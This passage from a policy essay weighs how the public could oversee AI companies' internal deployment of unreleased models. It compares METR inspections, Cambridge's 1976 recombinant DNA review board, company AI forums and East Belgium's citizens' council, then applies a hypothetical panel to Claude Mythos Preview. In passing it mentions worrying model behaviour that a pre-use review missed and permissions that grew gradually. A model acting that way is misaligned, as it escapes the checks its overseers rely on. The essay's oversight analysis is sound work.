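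A firm schedule would be far more useful to the public than a tentative one. Suppose METR announced that it would inspect the companies every year from 16 February to 16 March and from 16 August to 16 September, and publish on 19 May and 19 November. Even without knowing that any particular model existed, the organisers of a citizens' panel could recruit members in March, brief them in April and convene them in the last week of May, soon after the findings came out.

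They could also get involved before the window opened. METR has to design its questions in advance, so a panel that met in January could propose some, such as how much agent-written code people check. In May, members could see whether METR had asked those questions and whether the companies had answered. In November, they could find out whether anything had changed since their recommendations, a second look that a release or an incident doesn't offer.

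The same calendar would be nearly useless for decisions about individual models. If a company opened a new model to its staff on 17 March, the day after a window closed, METR would first examine it in August and the public would first read about it on 19 November, 247 days after staff began using it. Staff would start and stop using some models between two windows. A company could also time a risky deployment to start just after the inspectors left, though embedded assessors who stayed all year would make that harder.

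A calendar could therefore support a public discussion of general conditions, such as which permissions no internal model should have without human approval. Evidence that is two or three months old is acceptable for that purpose, because a company's habits probably change more slowly than its models. METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months, which is a reason to hold the discussion soon after publication.

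Such a schedule would be dependable if METR's terms required the companies to commit to the dates in advance and allowed METR to name any that withdrew. Otherwise a company could avoid the panel's planned May discussion by withdrawing in April. The panel would also need someone to respond to it. METR can report its findings but has no authority to change how a company uses its models, and none of the four companies agreed to respond to the public's view of the results.

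## Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976: a citizens' board on research inside laboratories

Fifty years before METR's inspections, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, examined research inside university laboratories for the city government. The research used recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms. Biologists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted it for basic science, so there was no product to launch. The city council still halted the riskier experiments for about seven months while the board considered whether they were safe enough for the city.

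### How the laboratory became a public matter

Biologists themselves had raised safety concerns about the research. In 1974 many of them agreed to postpone some experiments, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, worked out the conditions for resuming them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, then drafted guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory, the second strictest kind, has limited access, sterilisation equipment and a special waste disposal system.

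Harvard planned to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory with $500,000 from the NIH, according to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025). Because this was building work, the city's permit process required a public meeting. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), notice of the meeting ran in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper. It mentioned research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA, and few people came.

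Several Harvard biology professors were already objecting. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected, and Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the laboratory went ahead. When a Harvard committee on controversial research reviewed the plan, worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe. The Boston Phoenix, a weekly newspaper, then ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary noticed the story, and it reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, called a public hearing.

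| Date | Event | Days since Harvard's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 1976 | Harvard advertises its public meeting | 0 |
| 8 June | The Boston Phoenix publishes its story | 110 |
| 23 June | The council holds its first hearing, and the NIH releases its guidelines | 125 |
| 7 July | The council votes for a pause | 139 |
| 6 August | The city manager names the board | 169 |
| 21 December | The board reports to the health commissioner | 306 |
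| 5 January 1977 | The council receives the findings and extends the pause | 321 |
| 7 February | The council passes an ordinance | 354 |

Harvard's notice met the legal requirement but gave residents almost no information. They didn't understand what it meant until dissenting scientists and a newspaper explained it nearly four months later. A short public notice about a new AI model could fail in the same way if it gave a name and a date but didn't indicate why the model mattered.

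### The pause

At the first hearing Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA experiments in the city for two years. Mark Ptashne, the molecular biologist behind the new laboratory, protested that this would also stop low-risk work already under way at both universities. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 instead for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. This account comes from Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time by a left-wing group of scientists critical of the research.

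Historians describe the pause differently. Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work, while Leber gives both that scope and a narrower one, and says the pause lasted six months. The narrower scope is more likely. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reported in January 1977 that a further extension would affect MIT because it had P3 laboratories ready, which fits a pause on P3 work. The six months are probably the original three plus a three-month extension recorded in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January Vellucci asked for another 90 days, and the council agreed to 30.

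The moratorium made little practical difference to Harvard. Its laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977, so the city would have had time to decide anyway. But without the moratorium, MIT could have started P3 experiments while the board was still hearing witnesses.

The pause had a known end date, which the council could change only by a public vote. Lower-risk work could continue, so the pause disrupted less research. Since nobody was doing the disputed experiments, the board could have recommended against them without asking anyone to undo months of work.

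Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day in 2026 that he thought it noble of the scientists to accept a pause, but that many residents took it as an admission of guilt.

### Nine residents and a hundred hours

The council let the city manager, James Sullivan, choose the members. In his letter to the council of 6 August, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without a fixed opinion. He also thought that people with an interest in the experiments should not control them.

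He therefore named nine residents from different parts of the city. The health commissioner chaired the board, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, was his deputy. The others were an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former councillor, a nun who worked for a hospital, a neighbourhood committee member and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University.

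Later accounts differ on whether the board had eight members or seven. By January Hayes was chairing a board of eight, so the commissioner had probably stepped aside, which would make sense because the board's job was to advise him. The figure of seven, in Cambridge Day, is harder to explain. Cambridge Day also reports that none of the members had done research in biology, though they included a doctor and a nurse. Not all of them were as neutral as Sullivan hoped, since Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People.

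Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research in Cambridge could harm public health in the city. To find out, it could request laboratory plans, ask the universities' own safety committees for reports and, with his approval, hire consultants. Separately, the city would ask Harvard and MIT to invite the health commissioner to every meeting of those committees and send him the minutes.

The members met twice a week and heard both sides, much as a jury would. By The Harvard Crimson's count, they listened to 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours. Their report came four and a half months after Sullivan's letter.

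### The findings and the ordinance

The board dated its report 21 December 1976, and the council took it up on 5 January. The board's members had agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. On 7 February the council wrote these conditions into law by nine votes to none. Vellucci voted in favour only after his proposal for a complete ban had failed, and he filed an affidavit to record his opposition, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

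The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned work more hazardous than P3. It also required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department, thought this precaution strict enough for P4 work. Hayes replied that it added one more safeguard without giving researchers much trouble.

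The universities also had to train all laboratory staff, write a safety manual, try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city. Each university's safety committee had to include a technician and at least one community member with no tie to the institution. A new city body, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

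One clause kept the federal standards of June 1976 as the city's baseline. If the NIH later moved a type of experiment to a lower containment level, researchers in Cambridge still needed the city committee's approval before they could use that level.

### Freedom of research and the consent of the neighbours

Two years before the hearings, the MIT biologist David Baltimore had described scientists as "stuck between self-determination of limits and imposition of orthodoxy". The main fear about freedom of research is the second of these, that an outside authority would go beyond safety and decide which questions scientists may ask. Ptashne told the council that the danger was "purely hypothetical". If a hypothetical danger is enough to stop an experiment, almost any new line of research could be stopped, since nobody can prove in advance that it is harmless.

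Many scientists also doubted that laypeople could judge the matter. Supporters of the laboratory called the hearings a circus, and Councillor Saundra Graham said that politicians "known to make crazy decisions" now had to settle a scientific dispute. Hubbard saw the hearings as a sincere effort by people new to the subject, and wasn't worried that some of them couldn't pronounce "recombinant DNA".

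Critics of the research argued that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it. Protesters in the hall carried signs reading "No Recombination without Representation", and Vellucci asked whether any of the scientists had bothered to write to the city about their plans. Hubbard argued that laboratory walls wouldn't contain the risk, because workers would carry bacteria out on their clothes and hair. Jonathan King, an MIT biochemist, objected that the NIH both funded and regulated the research, and compared this to letting the tobacco industry write its own safety rules.

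Another councillor, David Clem, noticed that Ptashne wanted to do the experiments because biologists knew so little about the genes of higher organisms, yet claimed to know enough to rule out serious danger. Ptashne could have answered that one can know how to contain an organism without knowing everything about its genes. Still, Clem's point has force whenever the people who run an experiment expect to discover its hazards by running it, as Anthropic did with early versions of Mythos Preview.

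The board avoided part of the argument about freedom. Scheffler quotes its report as calling the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". It never had to rule on whether some knowledge should be off limits, and apart from the ban on the most hazardous work, its conditions concerned how scientists worked and not what they studied. The board did say that weighing the risks and benefits should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The members also said that the fear of universities losing money or researchers had played no part in their deliberations. That protected them from pressure, but such losses matter and somebody should weigh them. Ackermann did so in the council, warning that if scientists couldn't work in their laboratories they would work in "their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb.

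The board's conduct is a fairly good answer to the charge of incompetence. Its members chose among containment measures that experts had designed and didn't try to invent their own. Hayes said that the extra conditions came from other groups' reports, and that the rule on weakened bacteria originated in a University of Michigan study. The residents decided how much caution to demand, and expertise helps less with that choice than with the biology.

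The result was more mixed on consent. Residents gained seats on the universities' committees and a city body with the power to inspect. But Sullivan had picked the board, and the people living closest to the laboratories had no vote on its members. When the biotechnology company Biogen applied to open in East Cambridge in 1980, a former board member told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened".

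### Later judgments

Scientists on both sides praised the board's work at the time, including Meselson, who supported the research, and the Nobel laureate George Wald, who opposed it. Krimsky later wrote that the outcome mattered less than finding another way to decide, without simply deferring to experts. But he had been a member of the board, and reviewers of his history of the controversy accused him of bias.

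In 1979 Rae Goodell, a communication researcher who had interviewed many of the participants, already called the episode a legend. She pointed out that Cambridge had used citizens' committees before, and that this one lacked the technical knowledge others had. Harvard was close to approving the laboratory when the hearings began. The two universities ran a publicity campaign, and the scientists who had argued within Harvard went on to dominate the public debate. Leber largely agrees, and adds that a rich archive of interviews and film at MIT later made Cambridge look more important than it was.

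These criticisms show that the board depended heavily on the experts who appeared before it, but they don't show that it had no effect. After the ordinance passed, Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge forbade research he wanted to do and that the NIH allowed. The city's new health commissioner knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions.

Later events favored the scientists who had called the danger hypothetical. By the time Harvard finished its laboratory, the NIH had relaxed its guidelines enough for Ptashne to do his experiments in an ordinary one, and nobody ever used the new rooms for P3 work. Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis has been linked to the technique since. The pause still wasn't a mistake, because in 1976 neither side could be sure, and finding out more delayed only some experiments by a few months. George Church, a Harvard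 geneticist who took part in the early research, says the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. The board's question was narrow, which made its task manageable but also made it more likely that misuse would be overlooked.

The city's oversight nearly lapsed within a few years. A 1978 ordinance accidentally repealed the 1977 rules, and in spring 1979 the Biohazards Committee's chair warned that it was losing too many members to function. Biogen's application revived both the rules and the committee. In 1981 the council voted eight to one, with Vellucci against, to extend the rules to companies. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

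### What an AI company's existing computers lack

Harvard had to build a new laboratory, which required a permit and a public meeting. That gave outsiders a known date for raising concerns and, in the end, more than a year before any P3 experiment could begin there. A company can start using a new model on computers it already has. If it builds a data centre, residents may see the plans, but these don't show which models will run there or what staff will let them do. MIT's P3 laboratory, which was already finished, is therefore a closer parallel to internal deployment than Harvard's planned one. The Cambridge dispute began over Harvard's plans, but the review also covered MIT's research.

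The NIH guidelines assigned each experiment to a level before anyone carried it out, so the council could pause the two highest levels and leave the rest alone. There is only a partial counterpart for AI. The laws in California and New York use a computing threshold, which measures the size of a training run and not its danger. Developers have capability levels, such as OpenAI's "Critical", but they assign these themselves, after testing a model that already exists. A city councillor in 1976 could look up what P3 meant in a federal document, but no public body has yet published a comparable scale for what a model may do inside a company.

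Both cases have had insiders willing to speak. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have told reporters that they fear their companies' strongest models. Speaking out was easier for Harvard's critics, who could discuss a colleague's plans openly and invite a councillor to listen. Even so, some biologists kept quiet for fear of being dismissed as left-wing cranks. An AI employee who brought an official into a meeting about an unannounced model would probably break a confidentiality agreement, and California's whistleblower protection covers only some staff.

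Commercial secrecy is an obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Biogen had valuable secrets, but its president still met the reconvened board, discussed the firm's waste and accepted regular inspections. The company resisted having to win its permit again every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. Scheffler found that biotechnology firms came to value Cambridge's rules for their predictability, and that lenders asked for proof of city approval. AI developers might likewise prefer a fixed review to an unpredictable one. But Biogen needed the city's approval before it could open, while no AI company needs such permission to give its own staff a new model.

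The largest gap is in authority. Massachusetts cities had broad powers to prevent anything that might injure public health, and the state's highest court later confirmed, in a case about toxic chemicals, that a city could be stricter than federal law. The AI laws in California and New York don't let either state stop a company from using a model internally. A city would also struggle to show that internal use was a local matter. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, argued in 1976 that the risk from laboratory research wasn't local: "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world". Vellucci could reply that the neighbours would be infected first, but people who live near an AI company's offices are in no more danger from its models than anyone else.

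A local rule can also fail if the work moves elsewhere. The chemist Walter Gilbert, a founder of Biogen, took some experiments to a British government laboratory because he feared delays in Cambridge, and the California firm Cetus set up just outside Berkeley to avoid regulation there. Biogen nevertheless chose Cambridge, partly because its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. An AI company could keep its engineers in a city and still move its model away, because they can run it on computers in another state.

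The pause is the hardest condition to reproduce. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a developer can stop its most advanced work, but the company chose when to stop and resume. In Cambridge, an elected council set the dates, and the universities complied. A few academic laboratories could bear a seven-month pause because their researchers could carry on with safer experiments. A pause that long would harm an AI company far more, and its competitors would keep working unless the pause covered them too.

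An AI company can also build a stronger model in seven months. A city that had paused Mythos Preview in February 2026 and kept to Cambridge's timetable would have finished in September, when Anthropic already had the stronger Model 2. The Cambridge board avoided this problem by ruling on a level of containment that covered many experiments, including ones not yet designed. A comparable pause for AI would have to cover a type of use, such as letting any new model change training code without human approval, while the rest of the company's work continued.

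## Who starts a public deliberation: AI company forums and East Belgium's permanent council

In Cambridge, the city manager wrote the question and appointed the residents who answered it, so he held agenda-setting power, the power to decide which questions a body takes up. AI companies have consulted the public similarly since 2023, by commissioning forums on subjects the companies choose. The German-speaking part of Belgium has a permanent council of residents that can choose its own subjects, so it might seem better suited to decisions that no company announces.

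### What the companies asked

Meta held a Community Forum on generative AI in October 2023. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024), 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the question "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" The organisers used Deliberative Polling, surveying participants before and after the discussions to see how their views had changed. Meta sponsored the forum, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, designed and ran it with the Stanford lab.

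Meta published the results in April 2024. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for the company that others could learn from the results too, and promised a similar forum in more countries. It is less clear what Meta changed as a result. Before publication, a Meta representative told the news site Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to use this kind of input, although its commitment was "very real".

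Anthropic used the answers it collected more directly. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say in AI development, asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants voted online on proposed rules and could add their own. Anthropic then trained a new model to follow the values they had expressed. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that developers shouldn't be the only people who decide how a model behaves.

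OpenAI paid other people to design the process. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants from OpenAI's non-profit arm for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, choosing from a list of policy questions. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the grants covered only how models behave, though OpenAI accepted that other matters, such as AI's economic impact, might also benefit from democratic oversight. When the work ended, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarised the lessons. OpenAI also said it was designing a process for collecting outside input and using it to train its models.

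These programmes are now two or three years old. Meta held another forum in October 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Participants discussed how AI agents should interact with users and how they should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's April 2025 analysis, the topic changed from chatbots to agents because people had begun to try agents. Agents also caused OpenAI's trouble in 2026, but the forum considered them only as products for users.

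None of these programmes asked participants about a company's own use of unreleased models, and no company forum on that subject from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The omission is understandable, because people can judge a chatbot from their own experience, whereas a forum on internal use would have to explain confidential work to outsiders. Anthropic's participants could in theory have submitted a rule about what the company's staff may do with a new model. But Anthropic was collecting principles for training a chatbot, and that training can't make the company wait before using it.

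Commissioning could suit internal deployment better than this record suggests. A company knows roughly when a new model will be ready, has the information a panel needs and can act on the answer. In late 2025, for instance, Anthropic could have asked a forum what conditions the company should meet before its staff use a model much stronger than any public one, without revealing that it was training such a model.

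The weakness is that only the company can start the process. If it expects an inconvenient answer, or wants to decide within a day, it can choose not to ask. Outsiders then cannot tell which questions it considered and dropped.

### How East Belgium's permanent council works

East Belgium has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which makes laws on subjects such as health and education. On 25 February 2019 the parliament voted unanimously to create the Permanent Citizens' Dialogue. Niessen and Reuchamps, who had helped to design the original rules, describe them in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (2020).

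The permanent part is a Citizens' Council of 24 people, chosen by lot from residents who have already served in a citizens' assembly. At first, members served for 18 months, with a third leaving every six months. Parliament has since tied their terms to the assemblies. The first council was chosen differently because there were hardly any former assembly members. The organisers invited 1,000 residents at random, 115 accepted, and a second draw picked 12 of those. The political groups appointed six more members, and another six came from an earlier panel on childcare.

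The council's main job is to choose topics. Under the 2019 rules, suggestions could come from the government, a parliamentary group, two council members or 100 residents. In the first round, the council considered only suggestions from the public and received 23. According to Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2024), in *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne*, it dropped ten because they lay outside the region's powers or were too closely tied to one place or personal experience. Only two of the other 13, on care workers and inclusive education, reached 100 signatures. Parliament later abolished the signature requirement because suggestions rarely met it.

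The council then writes the question and convenes an assembly of 25 to 50 residents. It decides how long the assembly will meet, appoints a moderator and suggests experts. A permanent secretary on the parliament's staff handles the practical work. Organisers choose the members by lot, balanced by age, gender, location and social background. Residents aged 16 or over, including foreign nationals, can take part, but most holders of public office can't.

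The members try to reach consensus on their recommendations. If they can't, four-fifths of them must agree, and they attach minority opinions to the report. The eighth assembly, on land use, began on 12 September 2026 with about 30 people, according to *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet* by the regional broadcaster BRF. They met five times and had handed over their recommendations by 8 November, according to BRF's *13 Empfehlungen*.

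Parliament has to respond in public. At a first hearing, assembly members present their recommendations to the responsible committee and minister. The committee and minister then state whether and how they will carry out each one, and must give reasons for any they reject. They discuss this response with the assembly members at a second hearing, and report on progress at a third hearing a year later. In the meantime, the council follows what politicians are doing. Parliament does not have to adopt any recommendation, because the Belgian constitution requires that its members remain free to decide.

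The whole cycle is slow. The council chose the topic of the sixth assembly, pupils' emotional skills, in March 2024. The recommendations reached parliament on 19 November 2024, and the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss II* records that the full parliament concluded the matter on 30 March 2026. BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027* reports that residents can suggest topics for the next round until 18 December 2026, for an assembly in autumn 2027. Even with a permanent council, every assembly has to be recruited and briefed from the beginning.

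### What evaluations have found

Gebauer and colleagues followed all 45 recommendations from the first two assemblies.

| Response from parliament and government | Number of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Full support | 8 |
| Support with minor changes | 7 |
| Support with major changes | 11 |
| Already exists, but could be better known or easier to use | 6 |
| Already exists, no action needed | 3 |
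| Refused | 10 |

Politicians gave some support to 26 of the 45 recommendations, but they considerably changed the aim of 11 of those. The other 15, a third of the total, kept their original purpose. These figures measure what politicians said they would support, because it was too early to measure what they had carried out. Gebauer and colleagues also couldn't tell whether politicians had picked the ideas they already liked. Several of the fully supported recommendations matched reforms already under way.

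A later count is more favourable. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies had some effect, either as written or in modified form. They led to changes such as scholarships for student nurses and councils of residents' relatives in care homes. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) also reports a ban on smartphones in schools. One assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total one, and the total ban took effect in 2025. It is hard to know how many of these changes would have happened anyway.

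The most useful finding for internal deployment is that members of the first two assemblies received too little information about existing laws and policies and the region's powers. Gebauer and colleagues think this explains why so many recommendations were largely symbolic or asked for things that already existed. The council responded by increasing the number of members in later assemblies and giving them an information booklet. A panel on AI companies would have more trouble getting the information it needs, because companies' internal practices, unlike East Belgium's laws, are mostly not public.

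El Herfi, Kies and Paulis compared eight permanent citizen participation schemes in Europe in *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (2025), a study for Luxembourg's parliament. They judged East Belgium's the most firmly anchored in law and politics, and found that the effect of such schemes depends heavily on political commitment. Some of the most detailed research on East Belgium comes from people who helped create the model, including Reuchamps. They have been fairly critical of it, though, and noted from the start that politicians and experts had designed the citizen participation scheme without involving any citizens.

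### A hypothetical standing panel in early 2026

Suppose a legislature had created a standing panel on frontier AI by the end of 2025. Its 24 members were chosen by lot and already understand how companies train and test models. They can give an opinion within 14 days of learning about an issue, far faster than an East Belgian assembly can, but they can only advise.

In one version the panel has no right to information. In the other, developers must notify the panel in confidence on the day they start using a new model internally, and must summarise any review they held beforehand. The table applies both versions to the dates of Claude Mythos Preview.

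| Date in 2026 | Known with no right to information | Known with confidential notice | What the panel could still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Nothing about the model | Staff have a new model, which has passed a 24-hour review | Staff permissions, human checking, perhaps the terms for partners |
| 26 March | The model exists and some customers are testing it | The same, and also that staff have used it for 30 days | Staff permissions and checking, but little of the release plan |
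| 7 April | When staff use began, what went wrong and how Anthropic rates the risk | The same published facts | Staff permissions, any general release, the next review |

Without a right to information, the panel would have had nothing to say about the model on 24 February. It could still have read the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that Anthropic introduced that day and objected that the company alone decides when an internal model is risky enough to report on.

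The panel would first have heard about the model from the leak on 26 March. Its opinion would have been ready on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced the model's release to partners. The opinion might also have addressed the wrong decision, since the Fortune article didn't mention that staff were using the model. The panel would have learned that on 7 April and could have given a better-informed opinion by 21 April.

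Permanence would have helped most here. If the authorities had instead appointed a new board on 7 April and it had taken as long as Cambridge's, it would have reported around 22 August. The standing panel would have been four months faster on questions still open in April, such as what permissions staff versions should have.

With confidential notice, the panel could have given its opinion on 10 March, 16 days before the leak. The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, so members who read an honest summary of that review might well have approved of what the company was doing. The most valuable request they could have made was for wider access in stages.

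The notice also would not have covered the gradual growth in the model's permissions afterwards, since there may never have been a day when a "new internal use" began. The panel would have needed regular updates or a separate right to hear about new permissions, as well as a right to hear about incidents.

Notice on the day a model opens to staff still comes too late to affect that decision. If the rule had required notice 14 days in advance, the panel could have answered by 24 February. Some advance notice was probably possible, but the members would then have given their opinion before the 24-hour review, with almost no test results. For them to see the test results and still answer in time, the company would have had to wait after the review.

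### What permanence leaves unsolved

A permanent body only partly solves the problem of decisions without a public date. It removes the wait to recruit people and teach them the basics, which matters a lot when a company can decide in a day. East Belgium gets only part of this benefit because its council passes each question to a new assembly. A panel on internal deployment would have to do the deliberating itself. This would be faster, but its members would gradually become specialists and so less typical of the public.

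Even as a permanent body, the hypothetical panel would have known no more about Mythos Preview on 24 February than anyone else unless it had a right to be notified. A standing body may be the easiest kind to give such a right to, since a company can't send confidential notices to a panel that doesn't exist yet. But lawmakers would have to create the right separately.

The body that creates a panel may also lack authority over the panel's subject. East Belgium's council can expect an answer because the parliament that created it has power over the subjects it discusses and has bound itself to give reasons. The council normally leaves out topics beyond the parliament's power. A panel created by California's legislature would face the same limit on a much more important subject, since the state can't currently stop a company from using a model internally.

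The legislature could still require companies to answer the panel, which would borrow the strongest part of the East Belgian system without giving the panel a veto. If a company had 14 days to accept each recommendation or explain in writing why not, Anthropic would have had to answer the opinion of 10 March by 24 March, two days before the leak. It could have refused every recommendation, but it would have had to give its reasons while it could still change staff permissions. Staff would have been using the model for four weeks by 24 March, so the exchange could only have changed how they used it.

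East Belgium's rules also suggest what kind of question to ask. The call for topics (*Themenaufruf*) from the Parliament of the German-speaking Community excludes yes-or-no and either-or questions because an assembly is supposed to collect possible solutions to a problem. That rule would exclude "Should staff get this model next week?" but allow "What should a company have to show before staff use a much stronger model?"

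### Capture, mandate and secrecy

One objection is that whoever pays for a standing panel, or supplies its information, will come to control it. East Belgium offers some support for this. Observers of the scheme report in Velghe, Bottin and colleagues' *The Ostbelgien Model* (2025) that at least one topic must now come from the parliament's Bureau, where all the political groups are represented. Pesch, a BRF journalist, reported that the council would choose from three suggestions. Parliament sensibly wanted advice on matters it was about to decide, which makes a response more likely. Velghe and colleagues still think parliament's influence over the agenda needs watching.

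The council has gained influence in other ways. It regularly sets up meetings with ministers about earlier recommendations, and its representatives can sit in on committee meetings. The decree also makes the assemblies mandatory, so a new government can't simply stop holding them. An AI company that set up its own permanent panel could abolish it at any time, which is a good reason to have a legislature set one up instead.

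Influence from the companies would be harder to prevent. Members would depend on developers for most of their information and might come to share the developers' views. METR, an organization full of experts, already softens some of its criticism to preserve good relations with companies. Replacing members regularly and giving them a right to hear outside critics would reduce this risk. But replacing members often also means losing what they have learned, and the companies' staff would then usually be the most experienced people present.

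Critics could also question the panel's mandate. Nobody votes for people chosen by lot, and those who agree to serve may differ from those who decline. In East Belgium, 115 of the first 1,000 people invited accepted. The public may not know that such a panel exists. According to BRF, the dialogue's organisers held an information event in its fifth year because few residents had heard of it, and only about three dozen people came. An AI company's decisions also affect people far outside any state whose legislature might create a panel.

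This objection would be decisive against a panel that could stop a model on its own authority. It is much weaker against one that can only ask questions and require reasons, because elected politicians would have given the panel that role and could take it away. A company's managers make these decisions now, and the panel's small mandate would add to the mandate of those managers, whom most of the people affected never chose either.

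Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. East Belgium's assemblies present their proposals and receive parliament's answers in public. Members of the hypothetical panel would have known about Mythos Preview for 30 days without being able to discuss it with their families, local journalists or most outside experts, so they would have had little chance to test their views against other people's. If they had approved the company's plans and something had then gone wrong, the company could have said that the public's representatives had agreed.

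Jurors also deliberate in private and then deliver a verdict in open court. The panel could similarly publish every opinion after 60 days, or as soon as the model became public if that came first. Its opinion of 10 March would then have appeared on 26 March, the day of the leak, and readers could have compared it with Anthropic's account in April. The panel could also immediately publish how many notices it had received and how many of its requests companies had refused, without naming any model.

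One of the 24 ordinary people on the panel might leak what a company tells them, and companies would worry about that. But Anthropic trusted dozens of outside organisations with Mythos Preview itself, and a notice to the panel would contain far less than those organisations knew.

Even if the secrecy were temporary, the wider public couldn't take part while the decision was open. During those weeks the panel would act on the public's behalf, much as a regulator does, and people outside it could judge its work only afterwards. The panel could limit this problem by discussing general rules in open meetings and holding confidential sessions only to discuss particular models. Members would then enter those sessions with standards that the public had already had a chance to criticise.
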